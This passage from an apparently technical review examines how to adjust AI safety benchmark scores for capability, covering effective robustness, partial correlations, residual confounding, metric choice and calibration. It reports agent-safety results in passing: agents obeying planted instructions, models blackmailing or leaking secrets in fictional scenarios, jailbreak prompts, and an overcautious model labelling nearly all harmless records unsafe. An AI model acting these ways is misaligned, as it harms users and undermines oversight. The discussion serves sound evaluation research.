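Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that effective robustness depends on which test set is used to measure reference accuracy. They trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and tested all of them on the shifted images in ImageNet-V2. The YFCC models generally had higher effective robustness when the reference was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models did when the reference was accuracy on a test set drawn from YFCC.

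A model tested on reference images unlike its training data gets a low reference score. The line then gives a low value for its shifted accuracy, and an unremarkable result looks like a surplus. Shi and colleagues' solution is to use a reference test from each training source and fit a plane instead of a line:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

where x and y are a model's accuracies on the two reference tests. They did this for captioned photographs from YFCC and from LAION, another web collection, and averaged the results over four shifted tests.

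| Models | Effective robustness, ImageNet reference only | Effective robustness, both references |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC models | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| LAION models | 5.96 | 0.00 |

The plane also fitted the models far better than the single line did. On a test of ImageNet categories shown as art and other renditions, R² rose from 0.216 to 0.982 for the comparison with LAION. The line had fitted so poorly there that a model's distance from it meant little.

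Shi and colleagues conclude that CLIP models don't have better effective robustness than standard classifiers. This conclusion fits the models they trained themselves better than the others. For larger LAION models that they downloaded and didn't use in the fit, the average surplus fell from 22.59 points to 1.30, but it was still 7.49 points on the art renditions. Models fine-tuned with a method that averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning kept an average surplus of 4.68 points, and they draw no firm conclusion about those models.

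There is also a case for keeping the original reference. Web collections contain drawings and sculptures as well as photographs, so accuracy on a test drawn from LAION may partly measure the breadth that makes a model robust. Adjusting for it would then remove some of the robustness being measured. Shi and colleagues assume that the reference sets resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted tests, and they acknowledge that the shifted tests may be more familiar to models trained on web data. Their result is best read as showing that CLIP's advantage came with its data. The advantage was still real, because the adjustment doesn't change CLIP's raw accuracy on shifted images.

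### Lines that slope down, bend or disappear

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) returned to the tumour images of Camelyon17 in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten copies of a network, each pretrained with a different random seed, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Repeating the retraining with ten different seeds gave 1,000 classifiers, in ten groups that each shared a pretrained network. Within nearly every group, the classifiers with higher ordinary accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy, and the number of passes accounted for most of the pattern.

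The slope was easy to miss because ordinary accuracy varied so little. It became obvious when Teney and colleagues trained more classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features of the images. It disappeared when they plotted all ten groups together and kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes. Those classifiers had similar ordinary accuracy but widely varying shifted accuracy, much as an earlier large study had found. Teney and colleagues also found inverse relations on four of five other datasets, and they argue that earlier studies missed these relations by sampling too narrow a range of models.

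A plot of finished models can therefore hide a trade-off that each developer faces during training, and this may also happen with two safety properties. If longer training raised one property and lowered the other in every model, differences between the models' starting points could still make the two scores look unrelated, or even make them rise together across models.

The line relating shifted accuracy to ordinary accuracy can slope down when a classifier uses a clue that holds in one source and misleads in the other. If cows stand on grass in the training photographs and on beaches in the shifted ones, relying on the grass raises ordinary accuracy and lowers shifted accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels in the training data can also reverse the line. They trained more than 400 networks with various settings on satellite images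 in which the region of the world gave a misleading clue to the label. Without wrong labels, ordinary and shifted accuracy rose together. When they corrupted labels with a probability of one half and trained networks until they fitted every training label, the relation became negative. When they used the same wrong labels but stopped training short of a perfect fit, the relation was positive, though weaker than without wrong labels.

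Sanyal and colleagues explain this with a simple linear classifier, trained on data where a few features determine the right answer and many others are irrelevant. To reproduce a wrong label, the classifier has to put some weight on irrelevant features. Each of these weights does little harm on ordinary data, but the small errors add up when a shift moves many irrelevant features in an unlucky direction. More training data brings more wrong labels to memorize, so in their simulations with label noise, larger datasets raised accuracy on ordinary data and lowered it on shifted data. Language models also learn from large datasets with many errors, but they rarely fit all of their training text exactly, so it isn't clear how far the result applies to them.

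Test design can also make the relationship between accuracy and test score nonlinear. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among more accurate models, scores rose steeply with accuracy. A single straight line fitted to all of them would have given some models surpluses and others deficits only because of how the photographs were chosen. Some safety benchmarks were also built to fool earlier language models. People wrote ANLI's statements about passages for this purpose, and AdvGLUE's alterations targeted earlier models too.

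Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used the line in *CNS-Bench* to test whether larger classifiers are more robust. They used an image generator to add 14 kinds of change, such as snow, fog or a cartoon style, to pictures of ImageNet categories at gradually increasing strength. Larger models lost less accuracy. To separate the effect of size from that of ordinary accuracy, they calculated the partial correlation between size and accuracy on the changed images, controlling for ordinary accuracy. It was −0.358 in the DeiT3 family, which has five sizes of one architecture. They conclude that the larger models did better because of their higher ordinary accuracy, not their additional parameters.

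The coefficient only weakly supports this. Taken literally, a negative value means that the larger of two equally accurate models does worse on shifted images, which is a stronger claim than that size doesn't matter. Dünkel and colleagues' table of accuracies seems to show the opposite. On generated pictures with no change added, all five models score 91% or 92%. Under the strongest changes, accuracy rises with every step in size, from 77% for the smallest model to 81% for the largest, and the small differences in accuracy on unchanged pictures can't explain that rise. The coefficient presumably uses another reference, such as accuracy on real ImageNet photographs, in which case the answer again depends on what counts as ordinary accuracy. With only five data points, −0.358 would also be well within chance, so the statistical significance they report probably comes from counting each network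 many times, once for every kind and strength of change.

### Building the same measure for a language model's safety score

Nothing in the definition is specific to images. To calculate effective robustness for a safety benchmark, a researcher could proceed as follows.

1. Choose the reference. For AdvGLUE it could be accuracy on the same questions before alteration. TruthfulQA has no unaltered version, so the reference would have to be a capability score.
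2. Choose the baseline models, ideally ones whose developers did no work on the property in question.
3. Correct percentages for guessing and put them on the logit scale. A capability score from principal component analysis has no upper or lower limit and can stay as it is.
4. Fit the line, leaving out the model under test, and check the plot for bends or for families of models that have lines of their own.
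5. Subtract the value on the line from the model's actual safety score.
6. Report the raw score beside the result, along with the raw gain over the same model before the safety work.

The most immediate difficulty is the scatter around the line. On ImageNet-V2, where R² is 0.996, standard models typically deviate from the line by only about 6% of the standard deviation of their scores. In Ren and colleagues' data, TruthfulQA's correlation with capability was 0.812, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.66 if the relation is linear, so models typically deviate by about 58% of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the typical deviation is 5.8 points. About 15% of ordinary models would then show a surplus of six points or more by chance, so model A's +6 would be unremarkable.

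Few large language models are available to fit the line. Miller and colleagues could train a thousand small classifiers, whereas Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models. With 26 models and the same scatter, the 95% prediction interval for a new model two standard deviations above average in capability extends about 13 points on either side of the line. Newer models are often even more capable than that, so the line has to be extrapolated to reach them.

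Effective robustness is also hard to measure when scores are near 100%. If the line gives 97%, no model can have a surplus of more than three points. On the logit scale, the step from 98% to 99% is as long as the one from 50% to 67%. On a benchmark of 400 questions, that step is only four questions, and chance alone moves a score of 98% by about 0.7 points either way. The line also stops separating models once most of them score near 100% on the capability tests used as the reference, because they then form a vertical smear like the one in Camelyon17.

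Choosing a reference is harder for language models than for image classifiers. Shi and colleagues' method requires knowing each model's training data, which most developers of leading language models keep private. A model trained largely on code may do poorly on medical and general-knowledge exams, so its capability score would be too low and an ordinary safety score would look like a surplus. A model whose training data included the exam questions would have an inflated capability score and an apparent deficit in safety. Using several capability references would help, but each one adds another weight to estimate from the same few models.

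It is also hard to find baseline models that had no safety work, because almost every chat model has had some. Base models have had much less, but a benchmark can relate to capability differently in base and chat models, as CrowS-Pairs does. On that benchmark, a line fitted to base models would slope the wrong way for judging chat models. For jailbreaks there may be no stable line, because the attacker adapts to the model.

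Finally, the line may move as developers change how they train. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 56 classifiers with the same architecture and training images but different training recipes. They measured how well 21 methods flagged images from outside the training categories when applied to each classifier. Up to the accuracy of the original recipe, 76.19%, the methods tended to work better on more accurate classifiers, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Most of the classifiers below that level were adversarially trained. Above it, where the newer recipes are, the correlation was −0.082. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the change to techniques that raise accuracy but make a classifier's outputs for familiar and unfamiliar images more alike. A line fitted to the less accurate classifiers would have been too high for the newer ones, making them seem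 to have a deficit.

A baseline fitted to language models from 2024 would have the same problem with models from 2026. Refitting it every year would keep it current but hide any improvement common to all developers. If every company halved its models' errors on TruthfulQA without making them more capable, the refitted line would rise too, and each model's effective robustness would stay at about zero.

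## Partial correlations between safety scores after adjusting for capability

Effective robustness adjusts a single safety score for capability. A claim of synergy involves two scores, so a researcher has to adjust both and then check whether they are still correlated. If models that are more truthful than expected for their capability also tend to be more robust than expected, something other than capability links the two scores. Partial correlation measures how strong that tendency is.

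### The calculation

As before, let a and b be the two safety scores' correlations with capability, and r their correlation with each other. The partial correlation is

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The partial correlation is the distance of r from the baseline ab, as a share of the largest distance possible. A partial correlation of 0.5 therefore means that r is halfway between the baseline and r's upper limit.

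Suppose truthfulness and robustness each correlate with capability at 0.9. Their raw correlation r must then lie within 0.19 of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If r is 0.81, which many people would call a very strong link, the partial correlation is 0. If r is 0.75, the partial correlation is −0.06/0.19, or about −0.32, so among models of equal capability, the more truthful ones tend to be less robust, even though the raw correlation is strongly positive.

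Dividing by a number as small as 0.19 also magnifies errors. A raw correlation of 0.84 instead of 0.81 would move the partial correlation from 0 to 0.16. With 26 models, the number Ren and colleagues had, the 95% interval around −0.32 runs from about −0.63 to 0.09, so the two properties could be unrelated at equal capability.

The same calculation works on ranks, and working through it model by model makes the effect of the adjustment easier to see. In this invented example, rank 5 is the best, and both safety tests have a rank correlation of 0.8 with capability.

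| Model | Capability rank | Rank expected on either safety test | Truthfulness rank | Surplus | Robustness rank | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1.4 | 2 | +0.6 | 2 | +0.6 |
| Q | 2 | 2.2 | 1 | −1.2 | 1 | −1.2 |
| R | 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 0 | 4 | +1.0 |
| S | 4 | 3.8 | 5 | +1.2 | 3 | −0.8 |
| T | 5 | 4.6 | 4 | −0.6 | 5 | +0.4 |

The expected ranks come from a straight line fitted to the capability ranks, and each surplus, or residual, is the distance from that line. The raw ranks for truthfulness and robustness correlate at 0.7, but the surpluses correlate at only 0.17, which matches the partial correlation formula, (0.7 − 0.64)/0.36. Capability therefore accounts for most of the apparent link. Only models P and Q have surpluses of the same sign on both properties.

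### What a noisy capability score leaves behind

The formula removes only the capability that the capability score captures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes capability as a construct, a quantity that can't be measured directly the way a person's height can. Benchmark scores measure it imperfectly, because a question may be confusingly worded or test conditions may affect the result.

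Suppose the researcher's capability score is a proxy that correlates at 0.9 with true capability, and its errors are unrelated to either safety test. Truthfulness and robustness, which correlate with true capability at 0.9, then correlate with the proxy at only 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Their correlation with each other is still 0.81, because the proxy's errors don't affect it. The partial correlation becomes (0.81 − 0.656)/(1 − 0.656), or about 0.45. The two properties have no link apart from capability, but the adjusted figure looks like a substantial synergy.

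| Proxy's correlation with true capability | Adjusted figure when the true one is 0 | Adjusted figure when the true one is −0.32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.32 |
| 0.98 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

With a capability proxy at 0.95, the trade-off disappears, and at 0.90 it looks like a moderate synergy. Imperfect adjustment can also cause the opposite error, leaving a false trade-off when one safety score rises with capability and the other falls, as TruthfulQA and sycophancy do.

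The average of a small set of tests can realistically have a correlation of 0.9 with whatever the tests have in common. If two tests correlate at r, the reliability of their average, meaning the share of its variance that isn't error, is 2r/(1 + r), and the square root of the reliability is this correlation. Ren and colleagues' capability tests correlate at 0.675 on average, which gives 0.90 for two tests. The equivalent calculation for all twelve gives about 0.98. But these figures only account for errors specific to individual tests. An average of twelve exams could be almost free of such errors and still miss an ability, such as planning or using software tools, that affects a model's score on a safety benchmark.

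Statisticians call the leftover association residual confounding, and it is not specific to language models. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. The two correlated at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times, and in 92% of the runs a statistically significant link remained after adjustment for the ratings.

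Larger samples raise the rate of false positives, because they make a biased estimate more precise. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's scenarios, with 30,000 people and fairly weak correlations of 0.2, researchers using measures with a reliability of 0.8 would find a nonexistent link 25% of the time, when the nominal rate is 5%. With a reliability of 0.4, they would find it 76% of the time. In the example with the 0.9 proxy, where the correlations are much stronger, the usual approximation gives a false synergy rate of about 44% for panels of 18 models, 62% for panels of 26, and more than 99% for panels of 100.

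Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which treat each test as an imperfect reading of a hidden quantity and estimate the links between the hidden quantities. When there is only one measure of the confounder, they suggest assuming a range of reliabilities and finding out where the conclusion changes. For a partial correlation this takes one line. If the capability score has reliability α, and a and b are now the correlations with that score, the corrected figure is

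(αr − ab) / √((α − a²)(α − b²))

Ren and colleagues report correlations with capability of 0.812 for TruthfulQA and 0.822 for ETHICS. Suppose the two benchmarks had a correlation of 0.85 with each other on the same models. Their partial correlation after adjusting for capability would be 0.55. Correcting for measurement error in the capability score would lower this to 0.51 if the score's reliability (α) were 0.96, the value for a twelve-test composite. The partial correlation would be 0.15 at α = 0.81 and zero at about α = 0.79. The evidence for a link between truthfulness and moral judgement beyond capability would therefore depend on how reliably the composite measures capability.

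Westfall and Yarkoni found a similar case in a personality survey. The trait honesty-humility predicted illegal drug use beyond five standard traits only if the questionnaires had a reliability of at least 0.78, but their measured reliability averaged 0.74.

Correcting for measurement error in the confounder reduces statistical precision. In Westfall and Yarkoni's simulations, when the confounder is strong, detecting a true partial correlation of 0.3 takes about 80 participants if the confounder is perfectly measured, 180 if its reliability is 0.8, and 1,200 if it is 0.4. Studies of language models have tested several dozen models.

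*The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, also has to estimate quality from benchmark scores. It reports that the error in its capability estimates is far from uniform. It calculates the index many times, each time with a different plausible set of capability values, and combines the results. The same procedure would give a partial correlation an interval that better reflects uncertainty about capability, but it wouldn't remove the bias, because every plausible set is a noisy version of the true values.

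### An adjusted comparison of agent-safety benchmarks

The most careful use of this method on recent models is the audit by Wang and colleagues. They tested up to 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers, on four benchmarks. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions planted in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful multi-step tasks. R-Judge has a model label records of other agents' work as safe or unsafe. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so it contributed little.

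Wang and colleagues measured capability by averaging standardized scores on 500 MMLU questions and on GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They ran both tests themselves under one protocol instead of using the developers' figures. They also measured three outcomes that none of the four benchmarks covers: success on 40 tasks that require a conversation with a simulated user, how often a model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in 100 fictional decisions, and how safely it handled 50 forbidden requests under each of three jailbreak prompts. They then adjusted the ranks for capability and correlated the surpluses, as in the example with models P to T.

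| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge specificity, adjusted | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| R-Judge balanced accuracy, adjusted | +0.19 | +0.04 | −0.20 |
| InjecAgent, adjusted | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm, adjusted | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Specificity is the share of harmless records that a model labels harmless. Balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe.

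More capable models completed more tasks but were, if anything, more likely to blackmail or leak. The correlation of −0.44 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.85 to 0.09. When Wang and colleagues added 19 models, the correlation among those was +0.07, and across all 40 models it was −0.16. The interval for the change from −0.44 to −0.16 includes zero, so it is unclear whether the newer models differ or the first estimate was too extreme. Either way, as with Ren and colleagues' benchmarks, the relation to capability depends on the safety property and the models tested, so a single capability adjustment can't work for every property.

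The only large correlation after adjustment is +0.72, between AgentHarm and safety under jailbreaks, measured on 19 models. Wang and colleagues resampled whole developers to obtain its interval, which runs from 0.17 to 0.97. A noisy capability score is unlikely to have produced this correlation. Residual confounding would require capability to correlate with both scores, and capability correlated with jailbreak safety at only 0.08 on these models, so the quality of the adjustment hardly matters.

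The +0.72 is not evidence of a synergy, however. Wang and colleagues think the two tests measure the same behaviour, because both record whether a model goes along with harmful requests. They showed seven language models neutral descriptions of the benchmarks and outcomes, without the results, and all seven classed both tests as measures of blocking harm. Both tests also use OpenAI language models as graders, which may make the same mistakes. The correlation is still useful because it suggests that AgentHarm measures something stable enough to show up in another test with a different format.

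The correlation also excludes two models that had no usable AgentHarm score. If both had scored 0.90 for safety, it would drop to 0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.90.

InjecAgent has a subtler version of this problem. The share of valid outputs ranged from 39% to 100% across models and tended to be higher for more capable ones (a correlation of 0.55). The InjecAgent score therefore tends to cover a larger share of a more capable model's answers, and adjusting for capability afterwards doesn't correct this. The score's adjusted correlation with task success is 0.09 if all invalid outputs count as safe and 0.30 if they all count as successful attacks.

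### A trade-off among seven models

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of +0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm scores. Early in the project, when they had both scores for only seven models, the correlation was −0.64. It then seemed plausible that models that refuse harmful tasks are overcautious and also see danger in harmless records.

Seven models are too few to establish the trade-off. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.64 runs from −0.94 to 0.22. Wang and colleagues also drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, and a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 or at most −0.5, about the share expected by chance if the two scores were unrelated.

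Other correlations also shrank as more models were included. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU was 0.85 among the first nine models and 0.16 among 20. The adjusted correlation between R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail was 0.41 on the 18 models that had completed all three main benchmarks. It fell to 0.23 on 25 models, below the threshold Wang and colleagues had set for continuing with that comparison.

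The correlation of +0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm has an interval from about −0.45 to 0.48, so a moderate trade-off between them is still possible. The smallest correlation that a study of n models has an 80% chance of detecting (80% power) is about tanh(2.8/√(n − 3)). With 18 models that is 0.62, the figure Wang and colleagues give. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with the same reliability takes about 29 models, and detecting 0.3 takes about 85. So, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, finding no detectable link between any safety score and task success after adjustment doesn't establish that there is none.

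Results from smaller panels of models are less informative. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of what language models leave out of clinical answers, compared five models' intensity of safety training with a gap measured in their answers. The correlation was 0.10, but statistical significance required a value above 0.90. A separate equivalence test also failed to show that the correlation was close to zero, with an interval from −0.79 to 0.85.

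*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) tested twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks rank the models similarly. The paper describes this result as consistent with the benchmarks measuring independent dimensions of safety, but with only twelve models, it is also consistent with the benchmarks sharing a modest common component.

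### Which metric to adjust

The R-Judge results depend on how a model's labels are turned into a score, a choice made before any adjustment for capability. The official metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model labels unsafe). The formula is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall).

Of R-Judge's 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that labels every record "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is 0.690. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with usable results, all of which can tell some safe records from unsafe ones. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records, but its F1 was 0.702, barely above the program's. The program's balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as guessing.

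The choice of metric also changes how closely R-Judge follows capability.

| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Specificity | 0.16 | 0.07 |

R-Judge appears to mostly measure capability when scored with F1 but hardly at all when scored with specificity, even though both metrics use the same labels from the same models. The choice of metric also changes the adjusted correlations. On the panel of 18 models, the adjusted correlation between R-Judge and avoiding blackmail is +0.41 with specificity and −0.46 with recall. Neither is statistically significant, but a researcher who had tried only one metric might have reported a synergy or a trade-off. Adjusting for capability can't correct a metric that rewards labelling everything as dangerous. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the best AgentHarm score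 of the 18 models, came close to doing this, labelling only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records as safe.

### When subtraction makes a score worse

Adjusting for capability can remove too little, but it can also remove something that belonged in the score. Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, studied this problem with surface features of text, such as length and word overlap, instead of capability. The method is the same in both cases. It predicts the score from the unwanted feature and subtracts the prediction.

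The adjustment worked when the experiment controlled the formatting directly. A reward model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them, scored four solutions to each of 353 programming problems: correct or buggy, with or without added comments. It preferred an uncommented correct solution to a commented buggy one only 50.7% of the time. Subtracting the part of the score that formatting predicted raised this to 58.6%. The average gap between correct and buggy code of the same format changed by less than 0.01, because correct and buggy solutions had comments equally often and the adjustment therefore removed no useful information about correctness.

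The results were worse on ordinary data, which had not been balanced in this way. One task was to score sentences by whether they answer a question. Subtracting the part of the score that surface features predicted helped on sentences where those features were misleading, raising the probability that a correct sentence ranked above an incorrect one from 0.706 to 0.882. Over all sentences, that probability fell from 0.932 to 0.836. A sentence that reuses a question's words is more likely to answer it, so subtracting word overlap also removed some information about relevance. Performance over all the data fell in every observational setting tested where the adjustment helped on the misleading cases.

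In a simulation, Weon and Kang varied how strongly an unwanted feature correlated with the quality the score was meant to measure. With no correlation, adjusting for the feature by subtraction improved the score's agreement with that quality from 0.783 to 0.951. With a correlation of 0.8, it reduced the agreement from 0.933 to 0.737. Some harmful cases in the simulation passed all the checks they had devised to run before an adjustment.

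Weon and Kang also showed how a harmless score can appear contaminated. They tested three language models as judges of code and found no detectable overall bias towards comments. They then selected samples in which most correct solutions had comments and most buggy ones didn't. With the same judges, the share of a judge's score that formatting could predict rose from zero to as much as 71%, because the judges were tracking correctness, which went together with comments in those samples. When correctness and comments coincided completely, subtracting the part of the score that formatting predicted lowered the judges' accuracy in choosing between solutions by 27 to 33 percentage points.

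Capability is related to most safety properties. Giving truthful answers takes some knowledge, for example, and TruthfulQA rewards that knowledge. If companies also do the most safety work on their strongest models, capability will predict real differences in safety, and adjusting for it will remove those differences. What remains may be largely noise and the habits of particular developers, so two adjusted scores can be uncorrelated even when the properties themselves are linked. The adjustment would also mislead if one property improved the other by increasing capability.

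We cannot tell from the correlation between a score and capability how much of that correlation is contamination. Weon and Kang recommend reporting the adjusted score beside the raw one, along with what the adjustment made worse elsewhere, and not adjusting when outside evidence shows that the unwanted feature and the intended quality are entangled. Their checks need an independent measure of the quality. For truthfulness, that could be human judgements of whether each model's answers mislead people, collected without reference to TruthfulQA. If the capability-adjusted TruthfulQA score matched those judgements less well than the raw score did, the adjustment would have removed some truthfulness along with the capability.

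## Benchmarks that separate safe behaviour from inability

Researchers can build a control for capability into a safety test instead of subtracting capability from the finished score. Subtraction works only as well as the capability measure, and it can remove part of the safety property too. Someone testing whether an agent will misuse a bank account, for example, can also record whether the agent managed to operate the banking app, and give it no credit for avoiding harm it was unable to do. Ren and colleagues recommend this approach because they doubt that researchers will keep following agreed rules, such as comparing safety scores only between versions of one model. Early work on robustness to corrupted images used metrics that controlled for ordinary accuracy, but later work drifted back to metrics that didn't.

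### Two ways to score calibration

Calibration shows how much the choice of metric matters. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so it can be calibrated without being accurate. The Brier score, a common metric, is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives to its answer being right and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

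Suppose a model is 90% confident in every answer and right 90% of the time. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, each right answer scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one scores 0.9² = 0.81, for an average of 0.09. A model that is 60% confident and right 60% of the time averages 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the whole difference comes from accuracy. A model that is 90% confident but right only 80% of the time averages 0.17. It is overconfident but still scores better than the calibrated 60% model.

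The Brier score splits into two terms:

Brier score = E[(acc(c) − c)²] + E[acc(c) × (1 − acc(c))]

Here c is the model's confidence, acc(c) is the share of correct answers among those given with confidence c, and E is the average over all answers. The left term is the calibration error and the right term is the refinement, which shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. In the examples, the calibration terms are 0, 0 and 0.01, and the refinement terms are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.16. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the calibration term alone, so it is 0 for both calibrated models and 0.10 for the overconfident one.

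Ren and colleagues calculated how each metric correlates with accuracy, reversing the scales so that higher means better calibrated.

| Models and test | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models on MMLU | 0.955 | 0.201 |
| Base models on MMLU | 0.986 | 0.025 |
| Image classifiers on ImageNet | 0.985 | 0.152 |

The results barely changed when the researchers used other question sets or rescaled the models' confidence after training. They conclude that the Brier score can fairly compare calibration methods on one model, but mostly measures accuracy when used to compare different models.

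The choice of calibration metric also changes how large an apparent synergy would be. TruthfulQA's capability correlation is 0.812. If MMLU accuracy stands in for the capability score, and capability is the only link between truthfulness and calibration, TruthfulQA would have a correlation with calibration of about 0.78 using the Brier score and about 0.16 using RMS calibration error.

A model can have a low RMS calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two models each answer 75% of questions correctly. The first always states 75% confidence. The second states 100% confidence on half of the questions and gets them all right, then states 50% on the rest and gets half of them right. Both have a calibration error of zero, but only the second model's confidence helps users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. The Brier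 score separates the two models, at 0.1875 for the first and 0.125 for the second (lower is better). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) makes the same point about expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy without squaring them. A model can push its ECE towards zero by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence.

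They therefore also describe AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. In the example, it is 0.5, the same as chance, for the model that always says 75%, and 0.83 for the other. So although RMS calibration error has a low correlation with accuracy, it doesn't measure how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which users need.

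### Calibration in models from 2025 and 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability of being right. Some questions concerned facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The paper concludes that calibration is distinct from accuracy, partly because the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated. It also concludes that larger models are better calibrated.

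Both conclusions rely on the Brier score. In the published figures, the Brier score has a rank correlation of 0.91 with accuracy across the 15 models, so the finding about larger models may mostly reflect their accuracy. The top two models on the Brier score are also tied at 0.103 to three decimal places. ECE has a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, far above the 0.201 that Ren and colleagues found for RMS calibration error.

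Overconfidence probably explains much of this. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so a model that is right 95% of the time can be overconfident by at most 5 percentage points on average, while one that is right 5% of the time can be overconfident by 95. If every model states high confidence regardless of the question, calibration error is roughly that confidence minus accuracy, and it falls as models become more capable.

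Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, seems to be such a case. Scale Labs' leaderboard reports accuracy alongside RMS calibration error, which is based on each model's stated confidence. Kris Yotam's wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* lists Scale AI's figures from February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had 46% accuracy and 50% calibration error, Kimi K2.5 had 24% and 67%, and Amazon's Nova Pro had 4% and 80%. For all eight models in the main table, the two numbers add up to between 80 and 96, about what they would if each model stated one fixed confidence in that range for every question. The rank correlation between accuracy and good calibration is again about 0.81.

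RMS calibration error removes accuracy from the formula, but accuracy can still affect the result through how hard the test is for the model. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Moore (2026) found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. The same test is harder for a weaker model, so that model will tend to look more overconfident on it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) plots calibration error against accuracy for many models. The two were uncorrelated where its theory predicts good calibration. Where models were overconfident, there was little correlation beyond what the ceiling on overconfidence imposes.

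Calibration still varies between equally accurate models. In ConfidenceBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both right on about 69% of questions, but their ECEs were 0.198 and 0.096. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested five frontier models on 300 prediction-market questions that resolved after the models' training cutoffs. Accuracy ranged only from 64% to 69%, while ECE varied threefold. The paper describes calibration and accuracy as "largely decoupled". But a correlation would be hard to detect among five models with such similar accuracy, so the result is better evidence that something other than accuracy also affects calibration.

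Greater capability has not removed overconfidence. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports that among the proprietary models it tested, only Claude Opus 4.6 was almost perfectly calibrated, with accuracy and mean confidence both at 83.8%. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its mean stated chance of success was 61.7%, but it succeeded on only 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, whereas stating 10.3% for every conjecture would have earned a better score of about 0.09. It did tend to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it went on to resolve.

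A model's ability to sort its right answers from its wrong ones seems less tied to accuracy. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) ranked 20 models on both and found the orders roughly reversed. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 13th on accuracy and 2nd on sorting. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found that accuracy fell as models got smaller while a ranking measure like AUROC stayed stable, though it tested only five models. However, *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that a model's skill at the task also affects how well its confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones, and recommends a measure that accounts for this.

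Developers rarely publish any of these numbers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures.

### Honesty without credit for knowledge

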